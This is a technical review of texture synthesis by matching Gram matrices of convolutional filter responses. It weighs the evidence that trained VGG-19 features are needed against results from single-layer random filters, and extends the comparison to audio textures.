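# Texture synthesis from random-weight and shallow convolutional networks

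## How a texture is made by matching filter correlations

Texture synthesis makes new images of a material from one example. Given a photograph of bark, a program has to produce an image with different cracks that still looks like bark from the same tree. One method starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until the correlations between its filter responses match those of the example. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) made this method famous, using filters from VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to recognise objects in photographs. A year later, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel, Gatys and Bethge, 2016) reported textures of similar quality from a single layer of random, untrained filters.

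### What counts as a texture

Gravel, cloth and grass are textures because their statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017), in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, compare a texture to a swatch of cloth, which shows what the whole bolt is like. Under their formal definition, averaging any measurement, such as brightness, over all positions in one image gives the same result as averaging it at one fixed position over many images of the material. A collection of portraits does not meet this definition, because the upper halves differ systematically from the lower halves.

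Real photographs pass this test only roughly. Raad, Davy and colleagues (2017), in *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis*, point out that uneven light, perspective and variation in the material make most large photographs of textures change from one region to another.

Raad and colleagues also sort the existing methods into two main families. Patch re-arrangement methods cut pieces out of the example and stitch them together in a new order. The results can be very convincing, but they often contain large areas copied verbatim from the example. Statistics-based methods measure a list of numbers, called statistics, on the example and then generate a random image constrained to have the same statistics. Matching filter correlations is a statistics-based method, and its results depend on which statistics it uses.

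### Julesz's conjecture

The idea that a fixed list of statistics could be enough to define a texture goes back to Béla Julesz, who studied vision at Bell Laboratories. In *Visual Pattern Discrimination*, Julesz (1962) showed people pairs of computer-generated fields side by side and asked which they could tell apart without careful inspection. He proposed that the answer depends on the statistics of the pixels up to some order. First-order statistics, such as the mean brightness or the share of pixels that are black, are computed from single pixels. Second-order statistics, such as the average product of the brightnesses of two pixels five steps apart, are computed from pairs. According to his conjecture, two images with the same local statistics look like the same texture.

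In 1973 Julesz and colleagues suggested that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if their second-order statistics match. By 1978 they had refuted this by constructing pairs of textures that people distinguish at a glance despite identical second-order statistics and, in some cases, identical third-order statistics too. *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons* (Julesz, 1981) instead proposed that only the density of "textons" matters, meaning conspicuous local features such as bars and corners. Textons have proved hard to define mathematically.

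The counterexamples did not refute the general form of the conjecture. *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) states it as follows: there exists a set of functions φ₁, φ₂, and so on, such that if two textures have the same average value for every function in the set, samples of them look the same. The conjecture doesn't specify the functions, but one can test a candidate set by synthesising an image that matches the example on all of them and checking whether the two look alike. A single synthesised image that looks wrong is strong evidence that the set is missing something, whereas one that looks right shows only that the set was good enough for that example.

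Portilla and Simoncelli chose their statistics by hand. They split a greyscale image with a "steerable pyramid", a bank of oriented filters at four scales and four orientations, and measured 710 statistics. Seventeen describe the distribution of brightness in the image and in blurred versions of it. Another 125 are correlations between nearby positions in those blurred versions, which capture periodic patterns. The largest group, with 472 statistics, describes correlations between the strengths of filter responses across neighbouring positions, orientations and scales, such as those found along edges and at corners. The last 96 compare the phase of responses at adjacent scales, which separates edges from lines and helps reproduce shading. To choose the statistics, they synthesised a large library of textures, gathered the worst failures, added a statistic for the most noticeable missing feature,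 and checked that each earlier statistic was still necessary. Synthesis begins with white noise and imposes the statistics in turn, over about 50 rounds. The model handles a wide range of materials, but it bends straight bars into curves when the example mixes bars of many orientations, and it leaves ellipses unclosed.

Later models have mostly kept Julesz's idea and changed the measurements. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) observe in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* that the statistics in existing models are either designed by hand or taken from a network trained for another purpose.

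### Filters, feature maps and layers

A filter is a small grid of weights. The program lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. It then moves the grid one pixel and repeats this. Lecture slides from MIT give an example with a single row of pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter (−1, 1, −1). The eight responses are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. The only positive response is at the bright pixel with a dark neighbour on each side, so this filter picks out isolated dots.

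A filter's feature map is the grid of its responses over the whole image. Rectification, usually written ReLU, replaces negative responses with zero, which turns the map above into 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. In a colour image every pixel has three values, so a filter covering 11 × 11 pixels has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights.

A layer is a set of filters that all run over the same input, followed by rectification. A single-layer network does only this. In a deep network, the first layer's feature maps become the input to the second layer, whose filters extend through all of those maps, and each later layer takes its input from the one before in the same way. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers. Pooling steps in between shrink the maps by merging each 2 × 2 block of responses into one.

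A response's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it, and this region grows with depth. In a single-layer network, an 11 × 11 filter has a receptive field of 11 × 11 pixels. With stacked 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third. Pooling speeds up this growth because, when it halves a map's width and height, one step in the smaller map spans two pixels of the original map.

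The weights can be trained or random. To train a network, a program starts with arbitrary weights and changes them a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on some task. VGG-19 was trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. For a random network, the program draws the weights from a fixed distribution and never changes them. In both cases, the weights stay fixed during synthesis and only the pixels change.

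### The Gram matrix

Suppose a layer has N filters and each feature map has M positions. Write F_im for the response of filter i at position m. The Gram matrix is the table of average products between every pair of feature maps:

G_ij = (1/M) Σ_m F_im F_jm

Two feature maps with four positions each are enough to see how it works.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
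| F1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| F2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first diagonal entry is the average of the squared values of F1, G_11 = (1 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.25. The same calculation for F2 gives G_22 = (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The two off-diagonal entries are both the average of the product of F1 and F2 at each position, G_12 = G_21 = (0 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, where only position 3 contributes.

Reordering the positions as 3, 1, 4, 2 changes the maps to F1 = (2, 1, 0, 0) and F2 = (1, 0, 0, 1). The three sums are (4 + 1)/4, (1 + 1)/4 and 2/4, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. Any other order would give the same matrix, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. However, both maps must be reordered in the same way. If F1 stays at (1, 0, 2, 0) while F2 alone changes to (1, 1, 0, 0), the diagonal entries keep their values but G_12 drops to 0.25.

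The matrix records how strongly each feature responds and which features occur together at the same position, but not where that position is. In *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation*, Berger and Memisevic (2016) tested what the off-diagonal entries contribute by matching only the diagonal, and parts of different objects from the reference image ran into one another. They also pointed out that a product of responses at one position carries no direct information about what lies a brick's length away, and that the standard method with VGG-19 does poorly on regular brick walls.

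Many authors call the entries "correlations", although strictly a correlation would first subtract each map's mean. Gatys and colleagues omit the factor 1/M, but including it makes the values comparable across examples of different sizes.

Although the correlations discard position, overlap between filter windows keeps the pixels from falling into an arbitrary order. Two neighbouring windows of an 11 × 11 filter share 110 of their 121 pixels, so the responses in a real feature map cannot vary independently, and most reorderings of the columns in a table like the one above correspond to no image. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues count these overlaps among the constraints that preserve local structure. The image's borders can also reintroduce information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image appeared near the same corner in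 the synthesised versions. They traced this to feature maps that respond mainly along the image's edges, possibly because the network pads every image with zeros.

Rectification matters more than its simplicity suggests. Without it, each response is a weighted sum of pixels, F_im = Σ_p w_i(p) x(m + p), where x is the image and p runs over the filter's window. The average product of two such responses is

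G_ij = Σ_p Σ_q w_i(p) w_j(q) × [average over m of x(m + p) x(m + q)]

and the bracket is a second-order pixel statistic, of exactly the sort that Julesz and colleagues had shown to be insufficient. No number of unrectified filters in a single layer would get past their counterexamples. Setting the negative responses to zero breaks this identity and lets higher-order structure into the averages. Victor and colleagues credit Julesz with a version of the same point: second-order measurements can pick up features such as closure if they act on a pre-processed image in place of the raw one.

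Since G_ij equals G_ji, the matrix holds N(N + 1)/2 different numbers, with N on the diagonal and N(N − 1)/2 above it. Two maps give 3 statistics, 64 maps give 2,080, and 512 maps give 131,328. Doubling the number of maps roughly quadruples the number of statistics the new image must match, and a layer with 64 maps already has more than the 710 used by Portilla and Simoncelli.

### From noise to texture

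To synthesize a texture, the program first runs the example through the filters, rectifies the responses, and computes and stores their Gram matrix G. The remaining steps use no other information from the example.

Next it fills a new image with noise. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues draw each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1, while de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, draw from a Gaussian distribution. The noise image goes through the same filters and yields its own Gram matrix, Ĝ. The Gram loss is the squared difference between the two:

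E = Σ_i Σ_j (Ĝ_ij − G_ij)²

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues divide this by the sum of the squared entries of G, which makes it a relative error. When a model uses several layers, each layer has its own Gram matrix, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the layers' losses.

The program then has to find out which way to change the pixels. Differentiating the loss with respect to a single response in the new image gives

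∂E/∂F̂_im = (4/M) Σ_j (Ĝ_ij − G_ij) F̂_jm

wherever that response is positive, and zero where rectification has removed it. Take the example above as the target, and suppose the new image currently has F̂1 = (1, 0, 2, 0) and F̂2 = (1, 1, 0, 0), where the zeros are responses that rectification has cut off. The diagonal entries are already right. The off-diagonal entry is 0.25 and should be 0.5, so the loss is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. At position 1, where both maps are active, the formula gives −0.25 for each of them. At every other position it gives nothing, either because the partner map is zero there or because rectification blocks the change. Going downhill therefore means raising both responses at position 1, which makes the two features coincide more strongly. It also makes the diagonal entries too large, and later steps have to correct that.

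Backpropagation carries these derivatives from the responses to the pixels. A pixel affects the response at every window that covers it. Its derivative is found by multiplying the derivative of each of those responses by the filter weight applied to the pixel, then summing the products over all those windows and all filters. Training a network also uses backpropagation, but it changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

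Once the program has a derivative for every pixel, it changes the whole image slightly and repeats the cycle, recomputing the responses, Ĝ, the loss and the derivatives. The simplest rule would move each pixel in proportion to its derivative. Most of the work on Gram matrices uses L-BFGS, an optimisation method that stores the last few derivatives and uses them to estimate how the slope is changing, which leads to better steps. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues ran a version of it for up to 2,000 iterations, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They also multiplied the loss by ten million, because the optimiser stops when the loss is barely changing and the unscaled values were small enough to make it stop too soon. Zhao and Simoncelli used another optimiser, Adam, for 5,000 steps.

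The loss cannot go below zero, but it is not guaranteed to reach zero. *On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer Neural Networks* (2016), a mathematical analysis of the random-filter model, describes the descent as ending at a local minimum, an image that no small change improves. The samples vary because different starting noise leads to different end points. The example itself always has a loss of zero, and with enough statistics it may be the only image that does. The finished texture therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the statistics, as Portilla and Simoncelli had already acknowledged for their own model.

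### Where the credit belongs

The procedure works the same way with any filters. In *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) compute the Gram matrix from oriented filters much like those of Portilla and Simoncelli. Their 240 filtered images give 28,920 products, to which they add nine simple pixel statistics, and the resulting textures are competitive with those from VGG-19. Trained, random and hand-designed filters have all produced good textures, so it is hard to say what success with any one kind demonstrates. Portilla and Simoncelli wrote in 2000 that they could not rule out that a different set of measurements would do as well as theirs, or better.

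The two papers that began the dispute drew opposite conclusions. Gatys and colleagues tried random weights in the VGG architecture, found that synthesis failed, and called learned features crucial. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues concluded that neither trained filters nor a hierarchy of layers is critical, and suspected that the earlier attempt had failed because the optimiser stopped too early. But besides being untrained, their networks differed from VGG-19 in having a single layer, larger filters and, in some versions, thousands of feature maps. The two results therefore don't show whether a convincing texture is due to the training, the architecture, the number of filters or the statistic itself.

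## The case for trained features

In 2015 the best statistics for describing textures were still the ones that Portilla and Simoncelli had chosen by hand, but these statistics failed on some natural materials. Gatys and colleagues proposed to take the measurements from VGG-19, a network that had learned to recognise objects. The strongest form of the argument is that a network can only tell a thousand kinds of object apart in more than a million photographs if its filters respond to the structures in photographs, from edges in the early layers to things like fur and foliage in the later ones. An image that makes those filters respond together as often as the example does should then contain the same structures and look like the same material. Nobody had trained the network to make images, so if matching its features still produces convincing bark, the features must capture much of what natural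 images are like.

Gatys and colleagues concluded that trained features are both sufficient and necessary for good textures. Few would dispute that they are sufficient. The claim that they are necessary is much stronger, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one control experiment.

### The model

The convolutional layers of VGG-19 form five blocks, each followed by a pooling layer. Every filter covers 3 × 3 positions. Each layer has 64 feature maps in the first block, 128 in the second, 256 in the third, and 512 in the last two. Gatys and colleagues used these layers and left out the network's last three layers, which turn features into scores for object classes.

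They made two changes to the network. One was to replace the original pooling step, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring responses, with one that takes their average. During backpropagation, a maximum passes the derivative to only one of the four responses, while an average passes it to all of them. The textures came out slightly cleaner with averaging.

They also rescaled the weights so that every filter has a mean response of one over a set of images. This doesn't change the network's output, because halving the weights that the next layer applies to a filter's responses offsets doubling those responses, but it does change the Gram loss. Doubling a filter's responses in both the example and the new image would make a mismatch in that filter's diagonal entry count sixteen times as much. Without rescaling, a few filters with large responses could dominate the match.

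In the version of the loss that Gatys and colleagues used, layer l contributes

E_l = 1/(4 N_l² M_l²) × Σ_i Σ_j (Ĝ_ij − G_ij)²

where N_l and M_l are that layer's numbers of maps and positions. Dividing by M_l² makes up for the factor 1/M that they leave out of the Gram matrix, and N_l² is the number of entries in the matrix, so E_l is a quarter of the mean squared difference between entries. The total loss adds these terms with a weight of one for every layer in use and zero for the rest. Apart from this formula and the rescaling of the filters, nothing balances one layer against another.

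### What each layer adds

Gatys and colleagues synthesised the same textures five times to find out what network depth contributes. The first run matched only conv1_1, the first convolutional layer. Each later run matched every layer up to and including the next pooling layer. The architecture determines the number of statistics and the receptive field.

| Highest layer matched | Statistics in total | Receptive field at that layer |
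|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 2,080 | 3 × 3 pixels |
| pool1 | 6,240 | 6 × 6 |
| pool2 | 31,008 | 16 × 16 |
| pool3 | 195,488 | 52 × 52 |
| pool4 | 852,128 | 124 × 124 |

With conv1_1 alone, the results had little structure and were close to "spectrally matched" noise, which shares only the example's second-order pixel statistics. Adding each further stage reproduced larger structures. With all layers up to pool4, complex natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding layers above pool4 did not improve them further. Gatys and colleagues told the reviewers of their paper that the textures lose fine detail without the early layers.

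They ran the same series on an ordinary photograph instead of a texture. The output was a scramble of the photograph's parts, and the intact pieces grew larger as more layers were added.

This progression fits the idea that VGG-19 learns more about natural images from layer to layer, but there are other possible explanations. From the top of the table to the bottom, the features become more complex, the receptive field grows from 3 to 124 pixels across, and the number of statistics grows about 400-fold, and any of these changes could be responsible for the improvement. The first row fits poorly with a simple version of the trained-features view, since conv1_1 is a single layer of trained filters with rectification and produces little more than noise. Training is therefore not enough to make a layer of 64 very small filters synthesize textures well.

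Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that the full model fails on brick walls and other very regular, man-made structures. One reviewer had asked why they correlated only responses at the same position, when Portilla and Simoncelli had found other constraints very useful. Gatys and colleagues replied that these correlations were enough for high-quality textures, and that extra constraints would help the lower layers but make a negligible difference to the higher ones. Brick walls seem to be an exception. If Berger and Memisevic are right that the model fails because information about distance is missing, the failure is evidence against the Gram matrix more than against the training.

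### Cutting the statistics

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the model up to pool4 constrains it with more than four times as many statistics. A reviewer called this a potential red flag. With so many constraints, the method might be recovering the example's pixels, possibly shifted in position, and then it would hardly matter what the filters had learned.

In response, Gatys and colleagues cut the model down in three steps:

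- They kept one layer at each scale, conv1_1 and pool1 to pool4. This leaves 2,080 + 2,080 + 8,256 + 32,896 + 131,328 = 176,640 statistics, and the textures lost hardly any quality.
- They replaced the maps of each layer by 64 weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible, a technique called principal component analysis. Five layers with 2,080 statistics each make 10,400, and again they saw little effect on quality.
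- They dropped the correlations altogether and matched only the average response of each map. The five layers have 64 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 1,024 maps. The paper describes the results only as "interesting textures", so this cut did cost something.

The first cut does little to answer the reviewer, because it leaves 176,640 statistics, only 10% fewer than the number of pixel values. The second is much more convincing, since it leaves 10,400, or about 5% of the number of pixel values. The third, to 1,024 averages, may be the paper's best evidence for trained features. In their reply to the reviewers, Gatys and colleagues rated the resulting textures as significantly better than those of Portilla and Simoncelli, whose model uses 1,144 statistics at this image size. If they are right, the number of constraints cannot explain the advantage, and the features themselves must be more informative.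 However, they compared the textures by eye, and even argued that the full model's lead over Portilla and Simoncelli was too obvious to need quantitative analysis. They also did not test untrained filters cut to the same size, so it is unclear how much of the compactness comes from training.

Hand-designed filters can also be compact. DuTell and colleagues compared their model, which uses 28,929 statistics, with VGG-19 on 141 textures and reported equal overall quality with 30 times fewer statistics. That ratio is for the full VGG-19 model, and the version with 10,400 statistics is smaller than theirs. The claim of equal quality also depends on the measure. VGG-19 did better on three measures that compare images through the features of deep networks, which may favour it because some of them use VGG features. The hand-designed filters did better on six older measures, several of which, such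 as SSIM, compare two images position by position. Such comparisons are a poor guide to texture quality, because a good sample of a cracked surface, for example, should have its cracks in different places from those in the original.

### Other trained networks

For their first control, Gatys and colleagues replaced VGG-19 with the Caffe reference network, which is very similar to AlexNet, an earlier and shallower network. The Caffe network had been trained on the same task with the same photographs. Its textures were worse. They did not fully reproduce the structure of the example, even with all layers matched, and a faint artificial grid covered them.

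Gatys and colleagues attributed the grid to the network's larger receptive fields and strides. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between one response and the next, and in AlexNet's first layer it is four. A pixel's derivative therefore depends on its position within that four-pixel step, and the optimiser can easily leave a pattern in the image that repeats every four pixels.

This control shows that training on ImageNet is not sufficient. Gatys and colleagues accepted this, and said that the architecture is important and the learned features are equally crucial.

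Later experience with other networks supports the same conclusion. Much of it comes from style transfer, which matches the Gram matrices of a painting while keeping the layout of a photograph. ResNet, a more recent family of networks, recognises objects better than VGG-19, but Wang, Li and Vasconcelos found in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* that it transfers style worse. If learning to recognise objects made features good for style transfer, one would expect ResNet to do better.

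Some of these poor results may have little to do with the features. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes that most modern vision networks produce derivatives with a checkerboard pattern, which may make the image harder to optimise. Its remedy is to adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, instead of adjusting individual pixels. With this change, a network that had given unattractive results produced good ones. Its weights and the kind of loss were unchanged, so the earlier failure came from how the image was optimised.

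In their 2015 work, Gatys and colleagues also described convolutional networks as a model of the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and hoped that their textures would help to study it. In a broader comparison relevant to this aim, de Paolis and colleagues applied the method to 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and several ResNets, and some produced visibly better textures than others.

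They also grouped 5,640 texture images by the similarity of their Gram matrices and compared the groups with 47 categories that people had assigned, such as "striped" and "scaly". The best network's groups carried about 2.7 bits of information about the category, out of about 5.5 for a perfect match. The networks' scores had no significant correlation with Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how closely a network resembles human and monkey vision in object recognition (r = −0.13 for the overall score). However, 12 networks are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation, and sorting textures into categories is a different task from making them.

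### VGG with random weights

Gatys and colleagues based their claim that learned filters are crucial on the other control, a failed run of the VGG architecture with random weights.

The design is sound, and more informative than comparing different networks, because only the weights are supposed to change. If random weights failed even with settings that suit them, this would show that the architecture alone does not produce good textures and that training supplies something it lacks. But the result would apply only to one architecture and one way of sampling the weights.

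The settings may not have suited the random network. Synthesis depends on the scale of the responses, the balance between layers, the optimiser and the stopping rule. Gatys and colleagues do not report in the paper whether they rescaled the random network as they had the trained one, or what distribution they drew its weights from.

The paper also doesn't report how low the loss went, which matters a great deal for interpreting the failure. If the loss was close to zero and the image still looked wrong, the random network's statistics are missing something that people can see, as Gatys and colleagues inferred. But if the optimiser stalled while the loss was still high, the image never matched the example's statistics, so its appearance is no evidence about them. Early stopping, which Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect, would be one such case. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful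 Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, instead blame badly scaled layer weights.

Whatever the cause, one failed run cannot show that good textures need training. That would require ruling out every other scale, balance of layers, stopping rule and way of drawing the weights, and a single success with random weights would refute the claim. A reviewer of the paper by Gatys and colleagues had already complained that the failure of an untrained network was "too simplistic" an observation to explain how the process works.

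The laboratory that produced the 2015 paper came to see the question as open. Its short abstract, *Texture synthesis using random shallow neural networks*, lists factors that might be critical: the number of layers, the type of pooling, the link between a filter's size and its complexity, the training task, the network's performance on that task, and the data. The two controls had separated the effects of very few of these factors.

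### Reading object class from the Gram matrix

In the remaining experiment of the 2015 paper, Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize objects from the Gram matrices of images in the ImageNet training set. The classifier scores each class of object by a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer. With Gram matrices from pool5, the last pooling layer, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of new images, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19.

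This means that nearly all the information VGG-19 uses to identify an object remains when information about position is discarded. Gatys and colleagues considered this unsurprising, because an object's class does not depend on where it is in the picture.

The classification result does not show that the statistics are good for synthesis, because the two tasks have different requirements. Classification needs images of different objects to have different Gram matrices, while synthesis needs images with the same Gram matrices to look alike. The scrambled photographs show that statistics can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, since a scramble has nearly the same Gram matrices as the original photograph but looks nothing like it. When a reviewer called this inconsistent, Gatys and colleagues answered that VGG-19 would classify the scramble in the same way as the original,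 although people see an obvious difference. Object class was also easiest to read from pool5, whereas the textures had already stopped improving at pool4.

DuTell and colleagues have since tested directly whether the statistics that best distinguish textures are also the best for synthesizing them. They trained a single layer to compress their 28,929 statistics into 100 numbers, so that crops of the same texture ended up close together and crops of different textures far apart. They used the layer's weights to rank the statistics by how much they help to distinguish textures. Matching only the top 5,000 gave acceptable results, and matching statistics from the bottom gave extremely poor ones, so the ranking is somewhat informative about synthesis. But statistics picked at random did better than the same number from the top, and in some cases 1,000 random ones were enough.

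Their explanation is that the top-ranked statistics come largely from a few families, whereas synthesis has to constrain every visible aspect of the image. A statistic that has almost the same value in every photograph is useless for telling textures apart, yet an image with the wrong value may look nothing like a photograph.

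## The case for a single layer of random filters

In a 2015 paper, Leon Gatys, Matthias Bethge and a co-author called learned filters crucial. About a year later, Gatys and Bethge reached the opposite conclusion with Ivan Ustyuzhaninov and Wieland Brendel. In their 2016 preprint, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues reported that a single convolutional layer with random filters often makes textures as good as those from VGG-19, and sometimes better ones.

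In *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2017) considered whether a deep network, pooling steps, or training on natural images might be crucial. They concluded that good textures can be generated without any of them.

If a single-layer network with random filters and no pooling can produce good textures, then good textures don't require depth, pooling or training. Depth and training may still contribute, and in the preprint Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest that both serve as "fine-tuning" of the texture representation. The strength of this counterexample depends on whether the textures are good and on what the network has in place of the missing layers.

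### How to repeat the experiment

Every network in the preprint has one convolutional layer followed by rectification. A standard filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, with a stride of one and no bias. To keep the feature maps the same width and height as the image, the program pads each side of the image with (f − 1)/2 pixels of zeros for a filter of width f, or five pixels for an 11 × 11 filter. Before filtering, it subtracts from each colour channel that channel's mean intensity in ImageNet. Apart from the example image, these three means are the only image data the random networks use.

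The program draws each weight of a random filter from a uniform distribution centred on zero, with a range set by Glorot initialisation, a common rule for choosing a network's weights before training. When all the filters are the same size, the range has no effect on the loss. Doubling every weight doubles every response and quadruples every entry in both Gram matrices, but the loss stays the same because it is a relative error. The loss that Gatys and colleagues used in 2015 is not relative, so halving all the responses would cut it to a sixteenth.

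Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues started synthesis from uniform noise and ran up to 2,000 iterations of L-BFGS-B, a form of L-BFGS that can keep every pixel between 0 and 1. They used the implementation in the Python library SciPy, left the other settings at their defaults, and multiplied the loss and its derivatives by 10⁷.

The multiplication matters because SciPy's optimiser stops by default once no derivative is larger than 0.00001. A relative error of about one, spread over a couple of hundred thousand pixel values, can produce derivatives of roughly this size from the start, and they shrink as the match improves.

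Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the failed 2015 run stopped early in this way. To explain the failure, the early stop would have to affect the random network but not the trained one. That is plausible if the random network's responses were weaker, because the 2015 loss falls steeply as responses weaken. However, the preprint includes no new run of the VGG architecture with random weights, so the explanation remains a guess.

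### The filter sets

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also tested whether the source of a single layer's filters matters by comparing random filters with designed filters and filters fitted to images. All the filters are 11 × 11 pixels, except in the multi-scale set.

| Filter set | Source of the filters | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | Wave patterns, without any images | 363 or 3,267 |
| K-means | Ten million ImageNet patches, whitened | 363 or 3,267 |
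| K-means, no whitening | Ten million ImageNet patches | 363 or 3,267 |
| K-means, example only | Patches of the example texture | 363 or 3,267 |
| PCA | Ten million ImageNet patches | 363 |
| Random | Uniform distribution | 363 or 3,267 |
| Random, multi-scale | Uniform distribution, with filters 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 23, 37 and 55 pixels wide | 1,024 (128 per size) |

The Fourier filters are 121 wave patterns that can add up to any 11 × 11 patch in one colour. K-means sorts patches into a chosen number of groups, and the average of each group becomes a filter. Whitening rescales the patches beforehand so that all patterns of variation are equally strong; otherwise, broad, smooth changes in brightness dominate the grouping. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which the patches vary most.

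A Gram matrix holds 66,066 different statistics for 363 maps, 524,800 for 1,024 maps, and more than 5.3 million for 3,267 maps.

A colour patch of 11 × 11 pixels consists of 363 numbers, so 363 is the smallest number of filters whose unrectified responses can determine every patch completely. The Fourier and PCA sets do this by design, and 363 random filters almost certainly do it too. (PCA can't supply a larger set, because a patch has only 363 independent patterns.) Each set's unrectified responses are therefore weighted sums of any other set's, and the same is true of their Gram matrices. Without rectification, an image that exactly matched the example's Gram matrix on the random filters would also match it on the Fourier and PCA filters. Rectification breaks this equivalence, but the success of random filters is less surprising because their unrectified responses retain as much information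 about a patch as those of the designed filters.

The larger Fourier set shows one way filters beyond the first 363 can be useful. It applies each wave pattern to all three colours at once, with a weight of 1, 0 or −1 for each colour, which gives 27 combinations per pattern. One combination is all zeros and produces a blank map, and the other 26 form pairs of opposites, such as (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). The two maps in a pair differ only in sign, so after rectification one keeps the positive responses and the other keeps the negative ones. Together they preserve what a single rectified filter would lose.

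### What the textures look like

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues first compared the random sets and eight of the others on three textures, judging the results by eye. Even with 363 maps, every set captured much of the small and medium-sized structure. Some of this structure extended far beyond the 11-pixel window of any one filter, for instance in a texture of pebbles. Going from 363 to 3,267 maps generally improved the textures. However, each extra map adds constraints, and with enough of them the result can become a copy of the example.

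Random filters did at least as well as filters fitted to natural images. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues report no clear advantage even for k-means filters computed from the example itself. These filters consist of typical pieces of the texture that the program is meant to reproduce, so they should have done clearly better if tailoring filters to the material helped.

The k-means and PCA results are good evidence that fitting a single layer to image patches gains little, but much weaker evidence about training in general. Both methods only summarise what patches look like, whereas VGG-19's filters were trained for object recognition. A closer control would have been a single layer trained for that task, such as AlexNet's first layer, which has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. The 2015 experiments had shown that VGG-19's first layer does poorly on its own, but this is also weak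 evidence about training, because that layer has only 64 maps and its filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels.

The largest improvement came from mixing filter sizes. The multi-scale network produced clearly better results than every single-scale network on all three textures, and the structures it reproduced often extended across the whole image, as in a wall. It used less than a third as many maps as the largest sets and about a tenth as many statistics, so the number of filters can't fully explain why random weights produce good textures.

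### Large filters in place of depth

In a deep network, larger features are also more complex. A response at VGG-19's third pooling layer depends on a 52 × 52 pixel region, and the network computes it through eight convolutional layers, each followed by rectification. The laboratory's abstract *Texture synthesis using random shallow neural networks* lists this link between size and complexity as one possible reason for VGG-19's success, noting that larger filters in such a network are "more non-linear".

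The multi-scale network separates the size of the region a feature covers from the complexity of the feature. Its largest filters cover 55 × 55 pixels, slightly more than the region behind a response at the third pooling layer, but each response is still a single weighted sum of 9,075 pixel values followed by one rectification. If such simple features can reproduce large structures, some of the improvement Gatys and colleagues saw with each added stage of VGG-19 may have come from covering larger regions rather than from more sophisticated features.

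All 1,024 maps in the multi-scale network have the same width and height, so they can share one Gram matrix, which includes products between the responses of different-sized filters at the same position. The VGG-19 loss in the 2015 model contains no products between layers. Portilla and Simoncelli had already found it useful to measure how responses at different scales coincide. But the preprint includes no multi-scale run without the products between filter sizes, nor one with only the largest filters, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the large filters and how much from combining sizes.

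Filters of different sizes probably contribute about equally to the loss. If the program applies Glorot initialisation to each size separately, the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the filter's area. A 55 × 55 filter then sums many more pixels than a 3 × 3 filter but gives each a correspondingly smaller weight, so their average squared responses are about equal. Without this scaling, the largest filters could dominate the loss.

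Research on sound supports mixing filter sizes. Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss (2018), in *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures*, applied the method to recordings such as tapping and wind chimes. They first turned each recording into a spectrogram, a table of each frequency's strength at each moment. Time then replaces position in an image, and the frequencies replace the three colours.

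Antognini and colleagues got their best results from six single-layer random networks with 512 filters each. The filters span 2 time steps in the narrowest network, and the width doubles with each network up to 64 steps. A step is 4 milliseconds at their settings, so the filters range from 8 to 256 milliseconds. They call this range crucial because a filter is most sensitive to events about as long as itself, and real sounds contain events as different as a clap and the ringing of a bell. Each network has its own Gram matrix, so products between filters of different sizes do not seem necessary, at least for sound.

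A network trained on AudioSet, which has about a million ten-second clips with 527 labels, produced textures no better than those from random filters. Quality was measured on 168 recordings by comparing the labels that a trained classifier assigned to each original and to its synthetic version. A lower score means closer agreement.

| Method | Rhythmic sounds | Pitched sounds | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
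| Original converted to a spectrogram and back | 9.7 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Random networks, Gram loss only | 9.9 | 16.8 | 7.3 |
| Earlier model with hand-chosen statistics | 16.7 | 33.2 | 8.3 |

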